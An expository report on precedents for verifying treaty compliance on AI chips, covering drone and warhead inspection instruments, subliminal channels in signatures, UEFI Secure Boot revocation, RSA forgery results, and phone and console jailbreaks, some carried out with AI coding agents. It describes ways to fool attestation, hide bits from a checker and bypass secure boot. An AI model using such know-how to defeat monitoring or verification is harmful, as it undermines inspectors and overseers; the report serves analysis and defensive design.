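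Including a fresh random number in each request, as remote attestation does, makes this harder. The inspector cannot choose a new random number r after the inspection, because checking H(r || code) requires the code, and the inspector kept only a hash. But during the inspection, the inspector could prepare a secret list of random numbers and their matching hashes, then use one entry for each later check. The owner could still keep a copy of the approved code in spare memory, hash that copy on request and fly the drone with different code. A correct answer would therefore prove only that the drone has access to the approved code, not that it is running that code. Attestation would show which code is running if the inspector could trust the maker of the drone's protected hardware, but for a military drone that maker is probably a contractor of the inspected state.

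In-person inspections have the same problem. The owner will suspect that a reader brought by the inspectors copies the drone's code, and the inspectors will suspect that a reader supplied by the owner just displays the value they expect.

Mittelsteadt also proposes monitoring the drone without relying on its software to report on itself. Computers emit faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, which vary with the code they run. Engineers would train a sensor, attached to the drone, to recognise the normal patterns and report any others. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that detected malicious code in this way more than 99 per cent of the time. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming also affect the signals, so false alarms are likely. The inspector would also have to trust the sensor's reports in place of the drone's,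 even though the sensor would spend months in the owner's hands.

### Sealed sensors for a nuclear test ban

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union considered placing seismometers on each other's territory to detect secret nuclear tests. The host might forge the readings, and it might also suspect that the instrument was being used to spy. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops components for US nuclear weapons, worked on the problem for nearly two decades. Their seismometer would sit in a steel tube in a concrete-filled borehole, where it would detect attempts to dig it out. After both sides sealed the seismometer, it would generate a private key that neither side had a copy of and use that key to sign its readings. The readings would be sent unencrypted so that the host could see what left the site.

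Gustavus Simmons, Sandia's leading cryptographer, described the final scheme in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The scheme links two or more authentication systems, each supplied by a different party, and each party has to trust only its own. All the parties would have to act together to forge a reading without detection, and an outside arbiter could confirm that a reading was genuine. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key methods for a test ban with many members, because if the members shared a secret key, every state able to check a reading could also forge one.

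Simmons assumed that the instrument worked properly and that a party could cheat only by manipulating the data. This is reasonable for a seismometer, because other countries can compare its readings with those of distant stations. There is no second source for checking the output of a hashing device on a drone, and its signature would be valid even if the hash were false.

Signatures can also carry hidden messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet equipment in each silo would report whether a missile was there and sign the message so that the United States could not forge it. In many signature schemes, the signer adds a random number, so a single message has a huge number of valid signatures, and the signer can convey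 hidden information by choosing among them. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo in 1,000, and American officials checking the traffic would have seen only valid signatures. By 1998, a signature in the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits.

The United States never carried out the plan, mainly because of the cost. Since the work was classified, Simmons presented the problem to academics as a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that the warden reads. *On the limits of steganography* describes this as a ruse to interest them in treaty verification. The usual way to prevent someone from hiding bits in a signature is to use a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. A hashing device on a drone would need such a scheme too, because although the drone's owner can check the hash by computing it independently, bits hidden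 in the signature could reveal the drone's position.

### Radiation instruments that both sides must trust

States can share seismic readings, but measurements of a warhead are secret. The gamma rays and neutrons that can show whether an object awaiting dismantlement is a real weapon also reveal which nuclear materials it contains, how much of each and in what arrangement. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the information barrier, a device researchers have pursued since about 1990 to confirm that a weapon is real without revealing these details. It processes the detector's data out of sight and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Some barriers test for agreed attributes, such as more than two kilograms of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of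 a warhead that inspectors consider genuine because they chose it at random from deployed missiles.

With a barrier in place, the two sides must agree that its computer can be trusted. The host must establish that the equipment is safe to use near a weapon and neither stores nor transmits secrets, which is called certification. The inspector must establish that a "pass" comes from a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to produce one, which is called authentication. The two processes conflict. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that certification may give the host access to the equipment without the inspector present, and so a prime opportunity to tamper with it. After a measurement, the inspector has good reason to take the equipment apart, but the host has good reason to refuse because the equipment may still contain secrets.

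To get around this, the parties can build several identical units, choose some at random for use and dismantle others. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe a version in which the inspecting side supplies n copies, the host destroys n − 2 of them in testing, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. They put the probability that altered equipment escapes detection at no more than

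p = 2 / (n(n − 1))

With ten copies, this is 1 in 45. The formula gives the chance that the two remaining units are one particular pair out of n(n − 1)/2, so it applies to a cheat who needs both of them. But a single altered unit could be enough to leak a secret, and the chance that it is among the last two is 2/n, or 1 in 5 with ten copies. The inspecting side would have to supply 90 copies to reduce that chance to 1 in 45.

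Designers can make it harder for anyone to target their equipment by buying ordinary commercial parts without telling the seller what they are for. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that American laboratories used this blind buying, together with random selection, for an instrument they built between 2005 and 2008. But dismantling sample copies, however many, helps only if the examiner can recognise a hidden function in them.

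Yan and Glaser list American, Russian, British-Norwegian and Chinese prototypes. The United States demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, and Russia demonstrated its own to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009. No treaty has used any of them. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. As *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* explains, inspectors authenticated these counters mostly by checking that they responded to a known radioactive source, and did little or nothing to check their software for tampering. A counter with a hidden switch would pass such a test if the host left the switch off.

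### An Apple IIe as an inspection instrument

Most earlier information barriers ran on PC-type processors, several of them under DOS or Windows. Kütt and Glaser's first model used a modern circuit board running Linux. For their second, IBX II, they chose an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors, so inspectors could compare a sample chip with a public circuit plan.

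Kütt and Glaser also rely on the chip's age. A manufacturer in 1980 did not know that anyone would use the processor to inspect warheads, let alone with which detector and software, and so could hardly have built in a trap for that purpose. The machine is also so slow and has so little memory that hiding a working back door in its software would be extremely difficult.

Each gamma ray that the detector catches produces a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. An extension card turns the height into a number from 0 to 255. After 262,144 pulses, or two to three minutes at the expected rate, the program merges the 256 channels into 12 broad bins. It then compares the count in each bin, M, with the template's count, T, by adding up

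χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

over the 12 bins. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the object produces 10,300, that bin adds 300² / 10,000 = 9. Chance alone shifts a count of 10,000 by about 100, which adds 1, so a matching object should score around 12 in total. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their test and would leave the real figure to negotiators, who would have to allow for differences in age and manufacture between genuine warheads.

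The test used ordinary laboratory sources instead of weapon material. Cobalt-60 represented the genuine warhead, and the same cobalt-60 with a weak caesium-137 source beside it represented the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the scores clearly separated the two. In a separate comparison, the spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system. The program is about 4,000 bytes, so two delegations could read all of it and compare it byte by byte at every inspection, without needing a hash.

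Some parts of the instrument still need checking. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a state could order altered copies and pass them off as old ones. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age of the chips or using an X-ray microscope to compare them with the known circuit. The extension cards are new, and one contains a ready-made high-voltage module, although simple parts could replace it.

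The approach also works only for small computations. At 1 MHz, a 6502 could hash a megabyte of weapon-release code in about an hour, but it would take decades to hash a terabyte of AI model weights.

### Instruments without a processor

*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) presents two ways around the problem. One is to use vintage electronics, and the other is to use no electronics for the sensitive measurement. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with the second approach, in which neutrons pass through an object into non-electronic detectors. The host preloads the detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. If the object is genuine, the image and negative cancel out, and the inspector sees a blank result. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes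 behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test, so the host can't prepare a special negative for a fake.

Kowitt and colleagues keep the electronics but remove the processor and software. Their instrument sends pulses of neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within set time windows. A neutron's arrival time depends on its energy, and uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that would arrive at about 56 microseconds. The instrument counts arrivals between 54 and 58 microseconds, then arrivals in a second window where uranium absorbs little, and shows each total on a row of lights. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents inspectors from working out the warhead's composition from the ratio.

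The circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. But Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a doctored part during manufacture or shipping. They have not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the cables. The design is also less flexible, because measuring a different material means adjusting the hardware.

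Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had produced no viable information barrier. Kowitt and colleagues are also pessimistic about digital barriers, stating that current inspection techniques cannot confirm that a chip with millions of transistors contains no undeclared logic. They cite the journal version of Yan and Glaser's review in support. In the conference version, Yan and Glaser call both sides' fears of trapdoors and leaks "serious obstacles" and ask for a joint international effort to design a barrier that both sides can authenticate.

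These judgements concern chips that two rivals must both trust. A state may have good reason to trust a processor that it designed, made and guarded itself. Simmons's scheme for authenticating data required no more trust than that from each party, and one 2026 proposal for checking AI data centres also avoids digital chips that both sides would have to trust.

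## Secure boot in personal computers: who holds the keys and how trust is withdrawn

Since Windows 8 appeared in 2012, manufacturers have shipped most personal computers (PCs) with UEFI Secure Boot, in which UEFI, the standard firmware that starts a PC, checks each program that runs before the operating system. Most of these PCs accept programs signed by Microsoft, a signer that most owners did not choose. PCs show how secure boot works among parties that do not answer to one another, because many companies build the hardware, many publishers write the software, and millions of owners decide when to install updates.

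### Four sets of keys and hashes

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy with four parts, which the firmware keeps in protected storage:

- The Platform Key (PK) typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer. Its holder can change the list of Key Exchange Keys.
- The Key Exchange Keys (KEKs) may include one of Microsoft's and others from the manufacturer. The holder of any KEK can change the two lists below.
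- The allowed list (db) contains certificates and hashes of programs that may run.
- The revoked list (dbx) contains certificates and hashes of programs that may not run, even if db allows them.

Microsoft signs Windows and also start-up programs from other publishers. Publishers of Linux, the main free alternative to Windows, submit their first start-up program to Microsoft for signing because most PCs already have Microsoft's third-party certificate in db. Microsoft also issues updates to dbx. An owner can usually replace all the keys in the firmware's settings or turn Secure Boot off, but few do.

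A Windows PC starts as follows:

1. The processor runs the UEFI firmware. On many machines, the processor first checks the firmware's signature against a key whose hash the manufacturer burned into fuses.
2. The firmware finds small driver programs, called option ROMs, on add-in cards such as graphics cards. It checks each one against dbx and db before running it.
3. The firmware loads the Windows boot manager from the disk and computes its hash. If dbx contains that hash or the signer's certificate, the firmware refuses to run the program. Otherwise it looks in db for the hash or for a certificate that vouches for the signature, and one match is enough.
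4. The boot manager checks the Windows loader, and the loader checks the core of Windows and its first drivers. These later checks use Microsoft keys built into Windows instead of db.

On a Linux machine, the firmware first runs a small program called shim, which Microsoft has signed. Shim contains the Linux publisher's key and uses it to check the bootloader, usually GRUB, which then starts Linux. The publisher can therefore release new versions of Linux without asking Microsoft to sign each one.

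Most PCs also perform measured boot, using a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). One of its registers covers the PK, the KEKs, db and dbx, so a remote verifier can find out which signers a machine accepted and which revocations it had installed.

### Signed programs with flaws

When a publisher fixes a faulty program, the old version's signature stays valid. An attacker with administrator rights can therefore copy the old version onto a fully updated PC and exploit the flaw, even if the owner has never used the program. Preventing this requires an entry in dbx that blocks the old version.

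Four cases show how long this can take:

- BootHole (2020) was a flaw in GRUB that affected almost every version of Linux, as well as Windows PCs that had never run Linux but accepted Microsoft's third-party certificate. Publishers had to repair GRUB and obtain new signatures, and further flaws forced them to repeat the work in March 2021.
- BlackLotus, a malicious program that criminals sold for about $5,000, bypassed Secure Boot on fully patched Windows 11 machines by means of an old boot manager. Microsoft had repaired the flaw in January 2022 without revoking the old versions; it offered a revocation in May 2023, but left it off by default and planned no compulsory one before 2026.
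- PKfail (2024) was a failure of key management. About ten manufacturers had shipped hundreds of models, the earliest in 2012, with test Platform Keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", one of which had leaked, and each manufacturer had to issue new firmware to replace them.
- In June 2025, Microsoft revoked 14 files after the security company Binarly found that a signed tool for updating firmware could disable Secure Boot. The tool had been in circulation since 2022, and the revocation came more than three months after Binarly reported the flaw.

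The revocation list can also run out of space. PCs typically reserve about 32 kilobytes for it, and each hash takes 48 bytes with its label, so it can hold fewer than 700 hashes. The BootHole revocations alone, three certificates and 150 hashes, used about a third of the space. Shim's developers therefore introduced generation numbers, which work like the security version counter described earlier and block every older version of a program at once.

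Revocation can also stop an uncompromised PC from starting. If the PC still uses an old boot manager when that version is added to dbx, the firmware will refuse to start the operating system. Recovery disks and backups often contain old versions too. For revocation to be safe, the PC must therefore accept the new signer first, then install the new boot manager, and only then reject the old one. Microsoft cannot easily confirm that every PC has completed the first two steps.

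In August 2024, Microsoft released an update that revoked old Linux start-up programs. Microsoft intended the update to skip machines that had both Windows and Linux, but it failed to recognise some of them, and their owners could no longer start Linux. Microsoft did not fully repair the fault until May 2025. An organisation can reduce the risk of such failures by revoking programs more slowly, but attackers can exploit the signed programs in the meantime.

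### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

In 2026 Microsoft had to replace the certificates that Secure Boot had depended on since Windows 8. The news site Notebookcheck gives the three expiry dates below, and Microsoft lists the replacements.

| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | Purpose | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Authorises changes to db and dbx | A new KEK certificate |
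| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | 27 June | Signs other publishers' start-up programs and option ROMs | Two certificates, one for each use |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | Signs the Windows boot manager | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Microsoft says it split the second certificate so that an owner can accept the option ROM on a graphics card without also accepting every third-party bootloader.

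PC firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks signatures, because a PC's clock may be wrong and its owner can change it. The expiry therefore did not stop any machine from starting, but Microsoft could no longer sign new material with the old keys. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), a PC that has only the 2011 KEK can accept only dbx updates signed with that key, and Microsoft lost the ability to sign with it on 24 June. Such a PC keeps its existing revocations but gets no new ones.

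The replacement required many companies to cooperate. Microsoft could authorise additions to db with its existing KEK, but only the holder of the Platform Key could authorise a new KEK, so each manufacturer had to sign Microsoft's new certificate for its own machines. Some PCs also needed a firmware update first. Notebookcheck points out that Windows could fail to make the change if the firmware could not accept and retain the new certificates.

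Microsoft began replacing the certificates in 2024 and delivered the new ones to most PCs through the monthly Windows updates. It described the work as one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem (Help Net Security, *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*, 2026). PCs running unsupported versions of Windows received the new certificates only if their owners had joined the Extended Security Updates programme.

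In April 2026, Microsoft added a coloured badge to the Windows Security app to show each machine's certificate status. Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026) explains that an administrator could accept the risk behind a red warning, which turned the badge green. A green badge could therefore mean that the machine had the new certificates or that someone had dismissed the warning. A remote verifier would need the signed TPM record to tell the two apart. Microsoft also turned the badges off by default on servers and centrally managed company PCs.

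The June update made most supported PCs eligible for automatic certificate replacement, but Windows Latest reports that a "meaningful number" still had a yellow or red status when the deadline passed. On 14 July, Microsoft said it would continue installing certificates in the coming months. After the October expiry, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that machines without the 2023 certificates still started but no longer received security fixes for their start-up software. Microsoft warned that such machines might eventually fail to load newer operating systems, firmware or hardware (Maruccia, *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*).

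Expiry does not revoke a certificate. A PC that has received the new certificates normally keeps the old ones in db, so it will still run a faulty boot manager that Microsoft signed in 2015 unless dbx blocks it. Microsoft could block all such programs at once by adding the 2011 Windows certificate to dbx, but any machine or recovery disk that still depended on that certificate would then stop working.

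### Weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA

Secure boot also depends on the security of its signature scheme. PCs use RSA, whose public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can sign as the owner, so RSA relies on the product being hard to factor. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two results on RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old key length for which the product has about 309 digits.

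The first is a faster way to forge a signature without finding the primes. Schneier (2026) notes that the underlying attack dates from 2007 and that researchers carried it out in September, using 1,380 core-years of computing over five months (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two of DeepMind's AI agents repeated it in under four days with 391 core-years. At two cents per core-hour, that would cost about $70,000. Factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years, or roughly $90 million to $175 million at the same price.

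Besides money, the forgery requires enough access to make the signing device answer about four billion requests containing data the attacker chooses. The method does not apply if the device hashes each message itself. DeepMind tested the method on a software imitation of a signing device. For 32-byte hashes such as SHA-256, the researchers estimated that it was 1,600 times faster than the earlier method, but they did not run it on keys of a realistic size. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that some systems for signing software use security hardware with the affected interface. A manufacturer therefore has to control who can send requests to its signing device, even if nobody can copy the key out of it.

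DeepMind's second result is a theoretical method for factoring many 1024-bit keys together. The preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key, and each key would then take about a thirtieth as much, so breaking 30 keys would take about as much computation as breaking two separately. No one has implemented the method.

Neither result threatens current PC boot systems. Microsoft's 2011 and 2023 certificates use 2048-bit RSA keys, which Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes as still secure. Some older embedded devices may still accept signatures made with 1024-bit keys. NIST has long disallowed new signatures of this kind, but such devices would accept a forged one even if their manufacturers now follow that rule.

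In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number in about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, writes that 2048-bit keys are still out of reach of conventional computers.

### Post-quantum signatures for firmware

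A large quantum computer could break RSA at any practical key length. Microsoft's 2023 certificates still use RSA, so PC makers will have to change certificates again, this time to ones that use a different algorithm.

A new algorithm is harder to install than a new key. If a chip's boot ROM can check only RSA signatures, it will ignore any post-quantum signature added to the firmware. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It told operators of US national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant versions when buying equipment and to plan to replace hardware where necessary. Otto reports that the advice came a month before a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms.

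Ordinary office equipment outside government has the same problem. Keenan Skelly, who runs Divergent Labs, says in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) that laptops, routers and firewalls have cryptography set at the factory that their owners cannot patch, and that most organisations have not budgeted for replacing these devices.

One family of post-quantum signatures uses only a hash function. In its simplest form, the signer creates two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits of a hash, 512 in all, and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a firmware file, the signer computes the file's hash and, for each bit, reveals the first number of the pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes. To sign a different file, a forger would need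 some of the numbers the signer kept secret, and would have to find preimages of the published hashes to get them.

A key of this kind can safely sign only one file, because each signature reveals half of its secrets. The signer can prepare many such keys, put them in a Merkle tree and use the top hash as a single public key. A tree with 20 levels allows about a million signatures, and its 32-byte top hash fits into a chip's fuses. The standard schemes, LMS and XMSS, use a more compact version of this method.

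These schemes suit firmware because manufacturers sign relatively few releases. But the signer must never use the same leaf for two files. If a manufacturer restored its signing machine from a backup and lost track of which leaves it had used, it could reuse one and reveal enough secrets for someone to forge a signature.

ML-DSA, the general-purpose signature standard in CNSA 2.0, does not require such records. Its security depends on lattice problems being hard to solve, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's November results lowered the company's long-term confidence in it. Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* adds that independent reviewers found the new attack slower than known ones at the key sizes in use. A fast attack on lattice problems would not affect a hash-based signature.

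During the transition, a manufacturer can put both an RSA and a post-quantum signature on each file. Old machines check the RSA signature. New machines should require both, because a machine that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker scheme.

### Who signs under a treaty

An agreement on AI chips would have to settle who decides which software is approved. A rival state may refuse to trust the chip's vendor the way PC owners trust Microsoft. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the vendor's authority to the verifier, but the verifier could then approve spying software or refuse to sign an urgent repair. If it also controlled the revocation list, it could shut down the prover's data centres.

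If the verifier's certificate were added to db beside the vendor's, either party could approve software without the other, because UEFI requires a program to match only one entry in db. Requiring both parties' approval would take either chips that check for two valid signatures or a threshold scheme, in which each party holds a share of one private key and they can sign only together. A threshold scheme can produce an ordinary signature, so existing hardware could check it without any change to its boot ROM.

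The same arrangement would have to cover every key above the signing key. In a PC, a manufacturer with the Platform Key could install a new KEK and use it to add a third signer to db. The verifier would also need control over the Platform Key, or regular attestation reports showing that none of the lists had changed. PKfail shows the risk of relying on a machine's own start-up checks, since affected machines passed theirs for years under keys that nobody should have trusted.

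Joint control would slow repairs. Both parties would have to study each new version before signing it, and a prover that had found a useful flaw in the old version could delay the replacement or object to revoking the old version. An agreement could set deadlines for both decisions, but it would also need to specify what happens to the chips if a deadline is missed. If they keep running, the prover can keep using the flawed software, and if they stop, an administrative dispute could disable a data centre.

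## Phones, game consoles and graphics cards whose owners want to unlock them

The owner of a PC can usually turn Secure Boot off, so few people need to break it. Owners of iPhones and game consoles can't. Apple wants its phones to start only system software it has signed, and console makers want to stop people from playing copied games. Some owners object to these limits, and they can work on the device at home for as long as they like. A treaty verifier would be in much the same position as Apple, because it would rely on chips held by a party that may want to break the rules.

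In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk on Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) noted that people had modified every earlier game console to play copied games, but that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had resisted this for almost six years. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft treated the owner as the attacker and trusted only the processor, assuming that the owner could read or replace everything else, including the contents of the disk and the memory. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, but did not expect to make attacks impossible.

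### Boot code and keys inside the chip

An iPhone first runs the code in its boot ROM, which also contains Apple's root public key. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, Apple must sign all the later stages, including the bootloaders, the core of the operating system and the mobile modem's firmware. Unlike a PC owner, an iPhone owner cannot add another signer.

Each iPhone also has its own secret key in the Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the main one. Apple says the Secure Enclave passes keys to the encryption hardware through a special channel, which keeps them from the main processor and the operating system. A thief who removes the storage chip therefore can't decrypt its contents elsewhere, and one phone's key wouldn't decrypt the data on another.

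The PlayStation 3 shows the danger of relying on one secret for every device. All the consoles accepted software signed with the same private key. In December 2010, a research group showed that Sony had made a mistake with the random numbers in its signatures that let anyone calculate the key (Prado, *Breaking the console*). The hacker George Hotz then published the key. Sony sued him and later settled, but it could not easily revoke the key because the consoles' root of trust depended on it.

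Microsoft spread its secrets more widely in the Xbox One. Each key is available only during the start-up stage that needs it, and the keys change between software versions, so breaking one version does not help decrypt the next. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) notes that the boot ROM of the console's security processor was the only critical code outside this protection.

Engineers keep boot ROM code short so that they can check it thoroughly. The Xbox One's has about 19 kilobytes of instructions. But the factory builds this code into the silicon, and an update can change only the firmware in rewritable storage, which runs later. An attacker who uses a flaw to take over the boot ROM code therefore has control before any repair can take effect.

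Such a flaw can also make attestation worthless. In measured boot, an attacker who controls the boot ROM code could record the hash of the approved firmware and then start different firmware. The verifier would have to doubt reports from every device of that model, because a false report would look the same as a true one.

### The record of phones and consoles

The oldest consoles are poor evidence about secure boot because they did not have it. The first PlayStation checked that a disc was genuine but did not check the program on it, so owners could get past the disc check with a modchip, a small extra chip soldered to the circuit board. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) object in *SoK* that research on protecting circuit boards often cites modchips as a motive but rarely discusses implementation errors or security architecture.

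The table covers devices that check signatures from the first stage onward. It gives the first published break of the boot code in each.

| Device | On sale from | First published break | Years until then | Physical access needed | Could the maker fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4 | 2010 | 2010 | Less than 1 | Yes | Only in new models |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X | 2011 to 2017 | 2019 | 2 to 8 | Yes | Only in new models |
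| iPhone XS, XR and 11 | 2018 to 2019 | 2026 | 7 to 8 | Yes | Only in new models |
| Nintendo Switch, first version | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | Yes | Only in units not yet sold |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | 2013 | 2026 | 12 | Yes, inside the console | Not in units already sold |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | None known | – | – | Other flaws, by software updates |

MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that the 2019 iPhone flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. (A jailbreak removes the maker's restrictions on what a device may run.) According to Belic's *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (2026), Paradigm Shift, the Barcelona company that found the 2026 flaw, sells hacking tools to government agencies. Exploiting the 2026 flaw requires physical access to the device and an inexpensive hobbyist computer. Sims's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six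 years* reports that the iPhone 11 still receives Apple's latest operating system. An iPhone 11 with every update installed still has the flaw, but iPhones with the A14 chip or a newer one do not.

Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team, a group of Switch enthusiasts, disclosed the Switch flaw about a year after the console went on sale. They stressed in their notice, *Fusee Gelee*, that nobody could change the code on devices already delivered. Nintendo corrected later units at the factory.

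The Xbox One lasted longest. In March 2026, Markus Gaasedelen presented a break that gave control of the whole console, including the security processor. Jacobs, in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*, recalls that Xbox engineers had called it the most secure product Microsoft had made. The work required custom equipment and, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, between a hundred thousand and several million restarts. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the break impractical for widespread use. The break applies only to the original model. Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, lists protection against this kind of physical attack among the features of the later Xbox One X.

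The Xbox One may have lasted those twelve years partly because hobbyists had little interest in breaking into it. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* notes that Microsoft offers a developer mode in which owners can run their own programs, such as emulators of older consoles, so many hobbyists had no reason to break in. The previous console, the Xbox 360, was broken in 2011 by an attack that used cheap hardware, and Microsoft could stop the attack only by changing consoles it had not yet built.

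### Cheap attacks and rare jailbreaks

Most breaks exploit a flaw in signed software that runs after start-up and don't attack the boot code. In October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid published one for Nintendo's Switch 2, about sixteen months after the console's release. Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026) reports that it took about two weeks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex operated two consoles through remote-control equipment, and a smart switch pressed the power button whenever either console froze. Codex found a way in through a $25 programming app that Nintendo sold in its online shop.

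The jailbreak requires a connected computer, and the owner has to repeat it after each restart. *Researcher Claims To Have Successfully Jailbroken Nintendo Switch 2* adds that it does not give full control of the operating system. The published version also could not run copied commercial games. Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) reports that the app soon disappeared from Nintendo's shop, although copies already installed kept working.

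A jailbreak for the PlayStation 5 became public on 29 September 2026. It worked on system versions up to 13.60, which Sony had released only in late July. Bauer, in *Neuer PS5-Jailbreak trifft selbst aktuelle Konsolen*, notes that version 14.00 had fixed the flaws thirteen days before the jailbreak came out, so it worked only for owners who had not updated. Owners who use it risk losing Sony's online services. HotHardware's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* warns that Sony can permanently ban both the account and the console, and that new games such as Grand Theft Auto VI may require the newer system software.

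*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) says that even people with little expertise are now using AI tools to unlock consoles. Microsoft has set up a division called Xbox Labs partly to take advantage of the trend.

Public iPhone jailbreaks have become rare. The first one for iOS 26 appeared in August 2026, 326 days after the system's release. It worked only on the first two releases, 26.0 and 26.0.1, and only on phones with A12 or A13 chips, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). Apple's hardware defences probably explain part of this, but people who find flaws can also sell them or report them to Apple, and some former jailbreakers have lost interest.

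Professional researchers can still break current iPhones. On 16 October 2026 the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro that survived a restart. A week later it broke into Apple's new iPhone Duo on launch day through messaging apps, which does not require physical access to the phone. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that Calif published no technical details and that Apple fixed most of the flaws on 26 October. The jailbreak bypassed a type of memory protection that Calif had earlier defeated on a Mac in under a week, with help from Claude Mythos Preview. AI also helps defenders. Apple credited Anthropic with three of the fixes in the October update and OpenAI with four.

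### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. This is the closest precedent for an AI chip that blocks forbidden workloads, because the limit applied to what the chip could compute, whereas phones and consoles restrict which programs run. Ethereum miners were buying large numbers of graphics cards designed for games. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter*, a single RTX 3070 could earn more than $180 a month. For the RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February 2021, Nvidia announced a limit that would cut Ethereum mining speed by about half.

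The driver, the software through which a computer uses the card, looked for signs of Ethereum mining and slowed the card when it found them. The chip and its firmware were supposed to stop owners from substituting a driver without the limit. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware. Owners had been rewriting graphics card firmware for years, but PC Invasion explained that Nvidia now encrypted it. The chip also checked the firmware's signature, so an altered version would not work.

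PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that Nvidia first told the publication that nobody could hack the software to remove the limit, then said only that end users could not remove it. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore mining speed.

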